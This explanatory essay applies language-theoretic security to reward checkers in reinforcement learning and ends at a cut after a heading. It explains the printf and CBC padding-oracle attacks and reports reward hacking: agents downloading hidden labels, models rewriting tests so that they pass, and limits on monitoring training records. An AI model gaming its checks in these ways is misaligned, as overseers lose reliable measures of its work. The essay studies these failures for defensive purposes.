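# How a reinforcement-learning policy differs from a human attacker of an input parser

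## Parsers, LangSec and reward checkers

A parser is the part of a program that decides whether an input is valid and turns it into data the rest of the program can use. Browsers parse web pages, phones parse the packages they install, and mail servers parse messages from strangers. In *Parsers*, a keynote from the US defence research agency DARPA, Wallach (2025) places parsers at the outer edge of every program's attack surface. They are the first code to handle bytes that someone else chose. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is a school of computer security that treats all valid input as a formal language and input handling as the recognition of that language. Its founders had in mind human attackers who study a parser and then craft an input to defeat it.

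When reinforcement learning is used to train a language model, the model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program is a reward checker (much of the literature says "verifier"), and it does a parser's job of taking in text and accepting or rejecting it. If it accepts some wrong answers, training can push the model towards them without anybody having crafted them. LangSec's advice was written for defending against people, so some of it may not work as intended against a learning process. Working out which parts still apply takes a little formal-language theory.

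### Formal languages and the Chomsky hierarchy

A formal language is a set of strings over some alphabet. *The Chomsky Hierarchy* (Chappell, 2026) gives the example of a language over the characters 0 and 1 that contains the empty string, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. A string's meaning plays no part in whether it belongs to the set.

Either a generator or a recogniser can define such a set. A generator produces every string in the language and no others, while a recogniser determines whether a given string belongs to the language. The usual generator is a grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules. One of Chappell's grammars has the three rules S → xSy, S → a, and S → ε, where ε is the empty string. Starting from S, applying the first rule three times and then the third gives S, xSy, xxSyy, xxxSyyy, xxxyyy. The grammar generates every string that has zero or more x's, then an optional a,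 then as many y's as there were x's. Engineers tend to write the grammar first, since generators are easier to construct, and build the recogniser from it. Every parser contains a recogniser, even if its programmer didn't think of it that way.

In the mid-1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into four levels by the kind of grammar that can generate them. Each level contains the one before it and needs a more powerful machine to recognise its languages. DePaul University's *The Chomsky Hierarchy* illustrates the lowest three levels with the patterns a\*, aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

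- Regular languages. The pattern a\* means any number of a's, including none. A finite automaton can recognise it: a machine with a fixed set of states and no other memory, which reads one character at a time, changes state, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. Regular expressions, the search patterns familiar from text editors, describe this level.
- Context-free languages. The pattern aⁿbⁿ means some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A finite automaton fails here because it has nowhere to keep a count that can grow without limit. Give it a stack and the job becomes easy: push a token for each a, pop one for each b, and accept if the stack runs empty exactly at the end. Nested brackets work the same way, which is why the syntax of most programming languages sits at this level.
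- Context-sensitive languages. The pattern aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds equally many c's. A single stack can match the b's against the a's, but by then it is empty and nothing remains to check the c's against. The recogniser is a linear-bounded automaton, roughly a general computer whose memory is only as long as the input. Data formats drift up to this level when they contain several length fields that must agree across the whole message, a design that Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, call notorious.
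- Recursively enumerable languages. Take the set of all program texts that eventually stop when someone runs them. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can recognise this set by running the program and accepting once it stops. For a program that never stops, though, the recogniser never answers. It can confirm members and cannot reliably turn away the rest.

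### The weird machine

An attacker usually wants to control the computation that follows parsing, not just to make the parser accept something odd. LangSec researchers call what the attacker controls a weird machine, meaning the unintended computer that a program becomes when crafted input drives it into states its designer did not plan. Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the expression to a 2009 talk.

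*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) uses printf, the C language's printing function, as one of its examples. The function takes a template such as "Total: %d" and replaces each % directive with a value from the stack, the region of memory that holds a function's arguments. Nearly all directives only read, but %n writes the number of characters printed so far to whatever address it finds on the stack. If a careless programmer passes a user's text to printf as the template itself, ordinary words are printed back as typed, but directives make the function read along the stack, and %n makes it write to memory. The amount of text printed beforehand determines the number written, and the value on the stack determines where it goes. The user therefore has an instruction that no one meant to provide, "store this number there", and can chain several of them into a program.

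Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* turned this picture into a definition. The programmer has in mind a machine with intended states and transitions, and the real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer. Dullien calls the computer's memory state weird if it neither corresponds to an intended state nor occurs on the way between two intended states. A weird machine results when the program's ordinary transitions run on weird states, with the attacker's input as the instruction stream. An exploit is a program for that machine that breaks a security property.

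Dullien used the definition to prove a result about a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. He wrote the server twice, once with linked lists and once with a plain array, and let the attacker flip any one bit of memory outside the registers. In the linked-list version, the attacker can extract another user's secret with one flip and a few ordinary-looking requests. In the array version, the flip gives almost no advantage, because an attacker without it can match the result with at most 10,000 extra requests, which is few compared with the 2³² possible passwords. How much an attacker can do with a memory error therefore depends partly on the program's design.

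### Six conclusions

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and a few collaborators developed LangSec around 2011. The project's home page, LANGSEC's *Language-theoretic Security*, says that software can be trustworthy only if its developers treat all valid input as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a recogniser of matching computational power. The project's practical advice consists of six conclusions.

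1. Input acts as a program on the code that handles it. Each symbol moves the parser from one state to another, much as an instruction moves a processor, so whoever writes the input steers the computation. Bratus and colleagues extended this in 2014 to every input whatsoever, including a string that someone matches against a regular expression. That case is harmless because the automaton has a few known states and can enter no others. With a complicated format and hand-written code, nobody can list the states that an input might reach.

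2. If the input language is Turing-complete, validity is undecidable. A language is Turing-complete when it can express any computation that a computer can carry out. Checking a script's spelling and punctuation stays easy. What no general method can settle is whether the script, once it runs, will do only permitted things. This is the halting problem, and Rice's theorem extends it to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A page of slogans from LANGSEC draws the moral that "no amount of programming or testing will get it right". Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, add a qualification: real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, though often hopeless in practice.

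3. Use the least powerful input language that does the job. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, regard computing power as a privilege, which designers should hand out as sparingly as access to files. If messages have no need of nesting, the format should not allow it. The search engine Elasticsearch shows the cost of generosity. It accepted queries written in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language, and its developers tried to filter out the dangerous ones. The filter failed, and attackers could run any code they liked on the server.

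4. Recognise the whole input before acting on any of it. LangSec writers call the opposite habit shotgun parsing: the programmer scatters checks through code that is already working on the input and hopes that one of them will catch each bad case. By the time a late check fails, the program has processed part of an invalid message, and its state is hard to predict.

5. Components that exchange data need equivalent parsers. A parser differential is a case in which two parsers read the same input differently, and it lets an attacker present one reading to the component that checks and another to the component that acts. Sassaman and colleagues describe a website certificate with four entries in its name field. The OpenSSL library returned only the first, an obscure site belonging to the attacker. Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two banks, and Firefox accepted it for any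 site at all. Mathematics limits what designers can verify here. An algorithm exists that decides whether two deterministic context-free grammars (those that a stack machine can recognise without guessing) describe the same language. For context-free grammars in general, no such algorithm can exist, and this is the main reason LangSec draws its line at the deterministic ones.

6. Reject malformed input and do not repair it. This cuts against Postel's robustness principle, the old Internet maxim that software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. Repair code is risky because it transforms the input, and attackers like to let that transformation assemble the harmful part for them. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel’s Robustness Principle*, present their advice as a stricter reading of the maxim and deny that they are attacking it.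 Jon Postel's specification of 1980 did ask programmers to tolerate technical errors, but only "where the meaning is still clear". Their replacement is to be definite about what one accepts.

Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's reports from January 2015 to June 2016 and estimated that 35 would never have arisen if the library's design had avoided the errors LangSec warns about. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. The figure of 35 is rough because LangSec's own advocates made these judgements, with hindsight, about a single library. None of the 47 came from an overly complex input language, so the survey supports conclusions 4 and 6 but offers hardly any support for conclusion 2.

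All six conclusions rest on a worst-case standard, under which a single bad input that the parser accepts is a breach. Sassaman and colleagues define a system's security by the computations that can and cannot occur in it "under all possible inputs". It does not matter how often such an input would turn up in ordinary traffic. This is sensible against a person, since someone who has found the one harmful input in a quadrillion can send it on the first try. The Internet standard that restated Postel's principle in 1989 already advised programmers to assume a network full of malevolent senders, whose packets would have the worst possible effect. The worst-case standard is thus built around an adversary who can go straight to the rare input.

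### The reward checker as a parser

A typical reward checker grades the answer to a mathematics problem in three steps. Suppose the correct answer is 1024 and the model's response ends with "Answer: 1,024." The checker first extracts the answer by searching for a marker such as the word "Answer". It then normalises the answer, in this case by removing the comma and the full stop. Finally, it compares the result with a stored reference and returns a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

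In LangSec terms, the checker recognises a language, the set of all responses that it rewards. Its designers intended that language to be the set of responses that answer the question correctly, but the two sets rarely coincide. A wrong response that the checker accepts is a false positive, and a correct one that it rejects is a false negative. For example, "Answer: one thousand and twenty-four" would be a false negative if the programmer never thought of number words. A fault is a property of the checker that makes it accept some wrong responses, and an exploit is an input that the checker accepts because of a fault.

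LangSec fits reward checkers well but imperfectly. Traditional parsers enforce form and leave meaning to later code. Wallach illustrates the gap with Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. A reward checker has to get meaning right as well, because "Answer: 1025" is well-formed but still wrong. The normalising step is also a mild form of the repair that conclusion 6 forbids. Finally, an attacker who exploits printf wants to run their own code, whereas an exploit of a reward checker succeeds as soon as a wrong answer earns a 1, so a weird machine is possible but usually unnecessary.

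For programming tasks, the model's response is a program, and the checker runs it against a set of tests and rewards it if they pass. Conclusion 1 then holds literally, and so does the premise of conclusion 2, since the response is written in a Turing-complete language. The tests cover finitely many cases, so the checker accepts every program that gets those cases right, whatever it does on other inputs. Some developers instead use a second language model as the checker, typically for answers that a simple comparison can't judge, and that checker has no written grammar.

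### The training loop

Training treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In one common method, the training process samples a group of responses to a prompt from the policy, say eight, and the checker scores each one. If two earn a 1 and the others a 0, the group's average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below. The training process then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the responses above the average and lower the probability of those below it. The difference between a response's score and the average, called its advantage, sets the direction and size of the change. This process repeats with new prompts for thousands of steps. The policy only produces responses, while the training process handles the sampling, scoring and adjustment. The policy before the first step is called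 the starting policy, and its tendencies determine which responses the checker scores early on.

### An invented checker with three faults

The calculations from here on use an invented checker with invented numbers. A team trains a model on problems whose answers are integers. The checker finds the line that begins with "Answer:", strips spaces and commas, converts digits or number words to an integer, and returns 1 if the integer equals the reference and 0 if it does not. The input language is about as simple as possible, and a finite automaton could recognise the valid answer lines. The programmers still left three faults in the code. Each fault has its own trigger, which is the feature of a response that sets it off. The starting policy's propensity, or probability of producing the trigger, is different for each fault. Under the worst-case standard, all three faults are breaches and there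 is no reason to rank them.

- Fault A accepts an empty answer. The reward variable starts at 1, and the comparison that could lower it runs only when there is something to compare. A response that writes "Answer:" and then nothing keeps its 1. The starting policy does this 1 time in 100, mostly when it breaks off early.
- Fault B needs two unusual choices in the same response: the answer stands in words instead of digits, and the answer line appears twice. The checker copes with either choice alone. When both occur, a rarely used branch compares the two lines with each other and never consults the reference, so any number will do. The starting policy makes each choice in 1 response out of 1,000, independently of the other, and therefore makes both in 1 out of 1,000,000.
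- Fault C accepts one fixed string of twelve letters. A programmer added a debugging branch that returns 1 whenever the answer is that string, and forgot to take it out. There are 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, strings of twelve lower-case letters, and this one appears nowhere except in the checker's source code.

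## What each attacker can see of the parser

Anyone who opens the invented checker's source code finds fault C within minutes, because the twelve letters are there in plain text. Someone who can only submit answers could try for a lifetime without guessing them. Human attackers can usually get a parser's code in some form, and when they can't, they compensate with knowledge of the input format. A policy in ordinary training has much less information about the parser, unless the model works as an agent on a computer that also holds the checker's files.

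### What a human attacker works from

Much of the software that handles hostile input, including OpenSSL, is open source, so the attacker can read it. When a vendor ships only the compiled program, the attacker can use a disassembler to turn the machine instructions into a readable listing. The listing lacks comments and most names, so it is slow to read, but it contains every branch of the parser, including those that no ordinary input reaches. The format's specification is normally public too, because others need it to write compatible software. The attacker learns from it what a valid message looks like and, more usefully, which optional features the programmer had to support and may never have tested together.

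The attacker can also install a private copy of the parser. On their own machine, they can stop it after every byte, inspect its memory and crash it as often as they like without the owner of the real target noticing. Someone preparing a certificate with several names in it, like the one that fooled Internet Explorer and Firefox, could test it on both browsers at home until it worked. Because the failed attempts happen on the private copy, the attacker can succeed on the first try against the real system.

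A competent reader of the invented checker's source will spot fault A by seeing that the reward variable starts at 1 and only one path can lower it. Fault B takes longer because the reader has to follow the branch for repeated answer lines and notice that the reference never appears in it, which a tired reader could miss. Fault C needs no analysis. The reader can then confirm each fault with one run on a private copy.

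### Attacking by query alone

A person without the source or a private copy of the parser can still learn a lot from how the target responds. In 2002, Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* how to decrypt messages without the key by asking a server the same yes-or-no question over and over.

The attack targets cipher block chaining (CBC), a common way of encrypting long messages. The sender cuts the message into blocks of, say, 8 bytes. Before encrypting a block, the sender combines it with the previous encrypted block by XOR, which flips a bit wherever the other input has a 1. Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender pads it with one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, three of value 3, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that it ends in one of these patterns, and in many systems reports an error if it doesn't.

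The attacker puts a block of their own, r, in front of an intercepted encrypted block, y, and sends the pair. The receiver decrypts y and XORs the result with r, so changing any byte of r changes the same byte of the final text. The attacker tries different values for r's last byte until the receiver stops reporting an error. The text then most likely ends in the byte 1, and XORing 1 with r's last byte gives the last byte of the decrypted block. With 256 possible values, this takes 128 tries on average. Next, the attacker sets r's last byte so that the text's last byte is 2, and varies the byte before it until the text ends in 2, 2. Recovering all eight bytes this way takes about 1,024 queries. XORing the decrypted block with the encrypted block that originally came before y gives the plaintext.

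Each query yields only about 0.06 bits, since recovering a 64-bit block takes 1,024 queries. The answers add up only because the attacker knows the padding rule. From a yes, the attacker can infer that the last byte is now 1 and which byte to vary next, whereas someone who didn't know the rule would learn only that the server accepted something. The attacker also knows that the text might already end in 2, 2, and checks by changing the second-last byte to see whether the padding breaks. Most importantly, the rule lets the attacker work out one byte at a time. An attacker who had to get all eight right before seeing a single yes would face 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 quintillion.

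Defenders can respond by giving the attacker fewer answers. In TLS 1.0, a protocol for encrypting web traffic, a padding error ended the session, so the attacker got one guess at a byte, with a 1-in-256 chance of being right. WTLS, the variant for mobile phones, sent the error as a warning and kept the session open, so the attacker could keep guessing. The leak was hard to remove permanently. According to *Padding oracle attack*, an archived Wikipedia article, the POODLE attack of 2014 revived it by making connections fall back to an older protocol, and OpenSSL's fix for one padding attack was found in 2016 to have made another possible. A team that trains a model can't limit its checker's answers in this way, because training consists of collecting them.

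Against the invented checker, a person who knows only the answer format would probably find fault A, because an empty input is one of the first things testers try. Fault B is harder, though someone who knows that the checker accepts number words and must handle repeated answer lines somehow may think of combining the two. The person could not feasibly find fault C, because the checker returns 0 for eleven correct letters just as it does for none, which leaves all 95 quadrillion strings to search. If it revealed how many letters were correct from the start of the string, at most 12 × 26 = 312 tries would be enough, much as in Vaudenay's attack.

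### One score per response

In the simplest setup, a policy has less information than a human attacker who can query the parser. Its prompt contains neither the checker's code nor a specification, and only the training process receives the score. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a response, including all its reasoning, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments models write in) but receives only one number at the end, often a 0 or a 1.

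Information theory puts a ceiling on what such numbers can carry. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. If one outcome is rare, the average answer carries less. For a checker that accepts a share p of the responses, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose the problems are so hard that the starting policy never solves one, and the checker accepts only the empty answers of fault A, which make up 1 response in 100. Each acceptance then carries log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, of information, while each rejection carries about 0.0145 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.081 bits per response. At that rate, a run of 76,800 responses yields at most about 6,200 bits, which is under 800 bytes.

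*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the bound. If the policy gives k responses to a prompt, the rewards carry k times H bits, and never more than k bits when the reward is yes or no. The limit rises as more responses succeed, reaching one bit per response when the checker accepts half of them. At that rate, the rewards for 76,800 responses carry at most 9,600 bytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, also allows one bit per response and calculates 320,000 bits for a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each. The same assumption gives 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, for the whole training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model.

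For comparison, a checker of 100 lines with 40 characters each is 4,000 bytes. Because code is repetitive, a good compressor might shrink it to a third of that, which is still more than the run's 800 bytes. A person can read the source in ten minutes, and it covers every branch, whereas the rewards reflect only the responses the policy happened to write.

Fault C shows why coverage matters more than volume. Its twelve letters amount to 12 × log₂ 26, or about 56 bits, so 6,200 bits would be enough to spell them out a hundred times over. Yet the run yields practically no information about them, because each rejection rules out at most one of 95 quadrillion possible strings. The training process probably learns nothing about fault B either. At the starting propensity, the expected number of responses with both triggers is 0.08 out of 76,800, and since the checker handles each trigger correctly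 on its own, there are no partial successes to guide training toward the combination. The run would produce about 768 examples of fault A, but from these the training process learns only that certain responses scored above their group's average, not that the reward variable starts at 1.

A few bits can still change a model a great deal. Morris and colleagues raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, from 76% to 91% on a set of school word problems by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes). Their table for a second training set-up lists the untrained model at 88%, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. Twenty-six bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the training presumably shifted it towards things it could already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a related point about picking the best of several finished training runs. A choice among eight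 runs carries at most three bits, but a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Similarly, 800 bytes of reward can't describe the invented checker, but may well be enough to turn a policy that leaves 1 answer in 100 empty into one that leaves nearly all of them empty.

### What nobody can tell from the scores

A human attacker has one more advantage that is easy to overlook, which is that they know their input is bad. Whoever forges a bank's certificate doesn't need the browser to tell them so. The training process has no such knowledge, and neither has a designer who looks only at the scores. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove how far this ignorance goes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training at issue here.)

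Suppose a fixed checker accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. The training record may hold everything the run produces, including the prompts, responses, scores, parameters and gradients. Two runs start with the same policy and use the same random numbers, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompt and response, the checker returns the same score, and the parameters change in the same way. The second step therefore starts from the same point in both runs, and the same is true of every later step. The two records are identical, so a monitor that uses only the record must raise the alarm in both runs or in neither.

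Knowing that exploits exist does not help to find them. For any labelling of the accepted responses as "right" or "wrong", swapping every label gives another that fits the same record, so a monitor's conclusion about a particular response is true under one labelling and false under the other. Moya and colleagues use the same swap to show that no correction based on the record alone can be guaranteed to make exploits rarer without also making correct responses rarer. This includes the common precaution of penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point, which limits how far the policy moves but does not control the direction.

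The proof rules out a guarantee that a monitor will be right, but a monitor may still be right by chance. The argument also no longer holds once somebody uses outside knowledge. For example, an engineer who sees hundreds of empty answers with full marks in the log will know at once that something is wrong, because an empty answer can't be correct. With fault B, the log shows a definite number, so the engineer would have to look up the reference or solve the problem to notice anything.

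Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to steer training, 95.2% were correct. They had taught the model the exploit beforehand by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, 30% of which were exploits, so the drop to 2.2% doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

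### When the policy can read the checker

A policy may have seen its checker's code before reinforcement learning begins, because many teams use training software written by others. Morris and colleagues ran their experiments in VERL, an open-source framework, with a reward for exact matches. Language models first learn from large collections of public code, which quite likely include popular answer-checking libraries and their bug reports, though outsiders can rarely confirm this for a given model. This exposure would make the policy more likely to write answers in the form that such code searches for, and perhaps in a form that it mishandles. If the programmer behind fault C had published the checker with the debugging string still in it, the policy's propensity to write those twelve letters might be far above one in 95 quadrillion. A policy can also defeat a checker without having seen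 its code, as a later case involving a language detector will show.

The larger exception is agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, opening files and running commands. If the tests are on the same machine, an agent can read them as a person would. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 31,000 public agent runs from three benchmarks and had annotators examine 456 of them closely. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%, including failed attempts. This rate doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in general, because the researchers selected the runs and the collection includes exploits that someone had elicited on purpose.

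Agents began to look around early in a run, but after a stretch of legitimate work, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success at 76%. Human attackers proceed in much the same order. Seeing something hidden was mostly a means to something else, since it was the first link in an exploit chain 69 times and the last link only 4 times.

In one task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. The checker ran in a separate environment, with the correct grouping hidden from the agent. The agent found the task's public repository online, downloaded the hidden labels, converted them to the required format and received full marks. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same reward.

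These were evaluation runs, which don't update the model, so they are evidence of what agents can find out but not of how that information would affect training. If a team trains an agent in such an environment, the ceiling of 0.081 bits no longer limits what the policy can learn about the checker, because a single file opened in the middle of a response can reveal more than the scores of the entire run.

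### What hiding the code buys

A cryptographic system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This rule is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs tend to leak, and a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design. The servers in Vaudenay's attack failed this test because an attacker who knew the public padding rule could recover messages from the way the servers handled errors, even though the keys stayed secret.

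For a reward checker, the reference answers and hidden test cases correspond to the key, and the checker's code corresponds to the design. The answers and test cases have to stay secret because a policy that can see them can copy them. If they leak, the team can replace them.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many of the exploits in their collection each of several isolation measures would have prevented on its own. Of the tasks that were open to leaks of hidden material, tampering with trusted files, undeclared inputs or untrustworthy scores, a separate environment for the checker would have protected between 82% and 95%, depending on the weakness. Hiding the checker's files until scoring time would have achieved most of that effect against leaks. Cutting off the network would have removed only 2%, since nearly all the exploits were local. These figures come from recorded runs, so they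 don't account for the other exploits an agent might have looked for if one had been blocked. None of the measures would have fixed checkers that treat a crash or a malformed output as a success, or checkers whose criteria don't capture the task.

Fault A is similar to the crash that counts as a success, since a missing answer keeps its score of 1. Hiding the code doesn't prevent it, because the starting policy leaves some answers empty without having read the checker. Secrecy protects almost completely against fault C until the string becomes known, and then not at all, because the string is in effect a password left in the design. Secrecy also keeps an agent from combining fault B's two triggers on purpose, but a long enough run can still combine them by chance.

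Secrecy can also make faults harder to find, because code that the policy can't read is often code that few colleagues have read. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record may show no sign of a fault, so somebody has to find it by reading the code or by checking accepted answers independently. It therefore makes sense to keep references and test files where agents can't open them, and to write and review the checker as if agents had already opened them.

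## Which faults a policy can reach

A policy can reach a fault if it produces the fault's trigger with non-negligible probability, either at the start of training or after changes that themselves earn reward. What counts as non-negligible depends on how many responses are sampled during training. In a run of 76,800 responses, fault A is within reach from the start, but faults B and C are not. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use a similar criterion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, where they call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

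A human attacker reaches a fault differently, by finding a condition in the code and working backwards to an input that meets it. This works just as well for inputs that people would rarely write by accident.

### Training as a filter

An idealised result shows how much training can do for a rare trigger. Many training methods reward the policy for accepted responses and penalise it for moving away from its starting point. For a single prompt, write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives response y, π(y) for the same probability under the trained policy, and r(y) for the reward. Training then maximises

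J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and the team chooses the number β that sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into J merges the two sums and leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π\*. *GIST* (2026) states the same fact as an identity: any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π\*.

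Two accepted responses, y and y′, both have a reward of 1, so the factor e^(1/β) cancels and π\*(y)/π\*(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′). Training therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this kind of training as a filter, since it moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones without changing the mixture of right and wrong among the accepted ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) derives the same reweighting by finding the policy that stays closest to the starting one while reaching a given pass rate.

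The invented checker illustrates this for faults A and C. With β = 0.1, the probability of each accepted response is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,026, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy solves one problem 30% of the time, never solves another, and leaves 1% of its answers empty on both. For fault C, suppose it writes the secret string 1 time in 95 quadrillion, which is a generous estimate.

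| Response | Solvable problem, before | Solvable problem, after | Unsolvable problem, before | Unsolvable problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30% | 96.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty answer (fault A) | 1% | 3.2% | 1% | 99.6% |
| Secret string (fault C) | 1 in 95 quadrillion | 1 in 30 quadrillion | 1 in 95 quadrillion | 1 in 960 trillion |
| Rejected answer | 69% | 0.01% | 99% | 0.4% |

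On the solvable problem, the share of empty answers triples and then stops growing, because correct answers still outnumber empty ones thirty to one, as they did at the start. On the unsolvable problem, there are no correct answers, so the empty answer takes over almost completely. The probability of an accepted response can grow by at most a factor of one divided by the share of responses that the checker accepted at the start. This limit is 3.2 for the solvable problem and 100 for the unsolvable one, and neither is large enough to make a useful difference to fault C.

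The filter works on each prompt separately, so totals across prompts are misleading. Across the two problems, empty answers make up 6% of the accepted responses before training and about half afterwards, although the odds have not changed on either problem. Li and colleagues found the same drift in a small model of their own, where the pooled share of wrong answers among the accepted ones rose by 0.057 under pure filtering. A rising total of exploits therefore does not prove that the policy has discovered anything during training.

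The result assumes that there is a penalty, that training reaches the optimum, and that the policy can adjust its responses to each prompt separately. Practical training often meets none of these assumptions. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, mostly sets β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, every policy whose responses all pass gets the same score of 1. The objective therefore doesn't favour the filtered starting policy over one that always gives the same accepted response, and the outcome depends on the path training takes. Li and colleagues show by derivation that plain gradient steps widen the lead of the likelier of two accepted responses, even if each prompt has its own parameters. Parameters shared across prompts have a further effect, which can widen or narrow that lead.

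How often a policy exploits its checker before training is therefore an imperfect guide to what it will learn. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that does so more often at first doesn't necessarily come to rely on exploits sooner. It also reports that a policy that hardly does so at first may still discover an exploit and quickly use it more. This is why the definition of reach includes later changes to the policy. Still, if the policy never writes fault C's twelve letters, training never reinforces them, with or without a penalty.

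### Exploits that take several steps

Suppose an exploit needs k separate choices, each with probability p and none useful alone. If the choices are independent, the policy makes all of them in the same response with probability pᵏ, and the first success takes 1/pᵏ responses on average. Fault B has k = 2 and p = 1/1,000, so one response in a million succeeds on average. A third such choice would reduce the rate to one in a billion, and a fourth would reduce it to one in a trillion. For someone reading the code, each extra choice is one more condition to satisfy, so their work grows roughly in proportion to k.

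Rewards for the intermediate steps change this. Suppose the team wants answers that a speech program can read aloud and adds a small bonus for number words. The policy already uses them in 1 response out of 1,000, so training has examples to reinforce and might raise the share to one half. The policy would then need only the repeated answer line, and the combination would appear in 1 response out of 2,000. Another 76,800 responses would contain about 38 examples of it, compared with an expected 0.08 from the original policy. The bonus brings fault B within reach even though it correctly rewards what the team wanted.

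If every step earns some reward, the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. A policy then needs roughly k/p responses to find k steps that each have probability p, instead of 1/pᵏ. With p = 1/1,000 and three steps, that is 3,000 responses instead of a billion, plus the time training takes to make each step common. Vaudenay's byte-by-byte attack on padded messages is fast for the same reason.

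The figure pᵏ also assumes that the choices are independent, and in real text they seldom are. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for decimal sums that was altered to accept any response containing a trigger word. When the word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, instead of adding the word to its usual working, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. The trigger word had come with a whole style of writing. Suppose the invented policy's number words came mostly from a formal style, like that of a cheque, which also states the amount twice. The policy would then make one choice perhaps half the time it made the other, and Fault B would start at 1 in 2,000 without a bonus. Multiplying the separate frequencies can therefore give a rate hundreds of times too low.

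### Small traces of cheating in earlier training

If the faults a policy can reach depend on the starting policy, changing that policy slightly should change which faults it learns to exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to make a target number. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test. It can solve the problem honestly, change the numbers or the target to make the problem easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The checker measures only whether the test passes, but the researchers also measure whether the model solved the original problem.

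The first reinforcement-learning runs used eight ready-made models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the game. All eight had access to everything the exploit required, so the difference came from what each model tended to do.

The researchers then fine-tuned models that had resisted, using 15,599 worked solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. This is a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models' cheating rates stayed close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rates of two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to peaks of 80% to 90%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the problems when it always chose the most likely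 next word. Llama-3.1-8B had the same preparation but did not learn to cheat.

Two further comparisons make it likely that the cheating examples were the cause. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero throughout. Three smaller models also started cheating earlier when cheating examples made up a larger share of a fixed total of 2,000.

The examples also influenced which exploit the policy found. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been given o4-mini's solutions, overwrote the test almost every time it cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, never changed the test, only the target. Both exploits were available to both models and earned the same reward. Each policy settled on one and rarely used the other, much as one would expect if training amplifies whichever exploit comes up first. A person might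 compare the two and pick the more reliable one.

### Inputs too dull to plan

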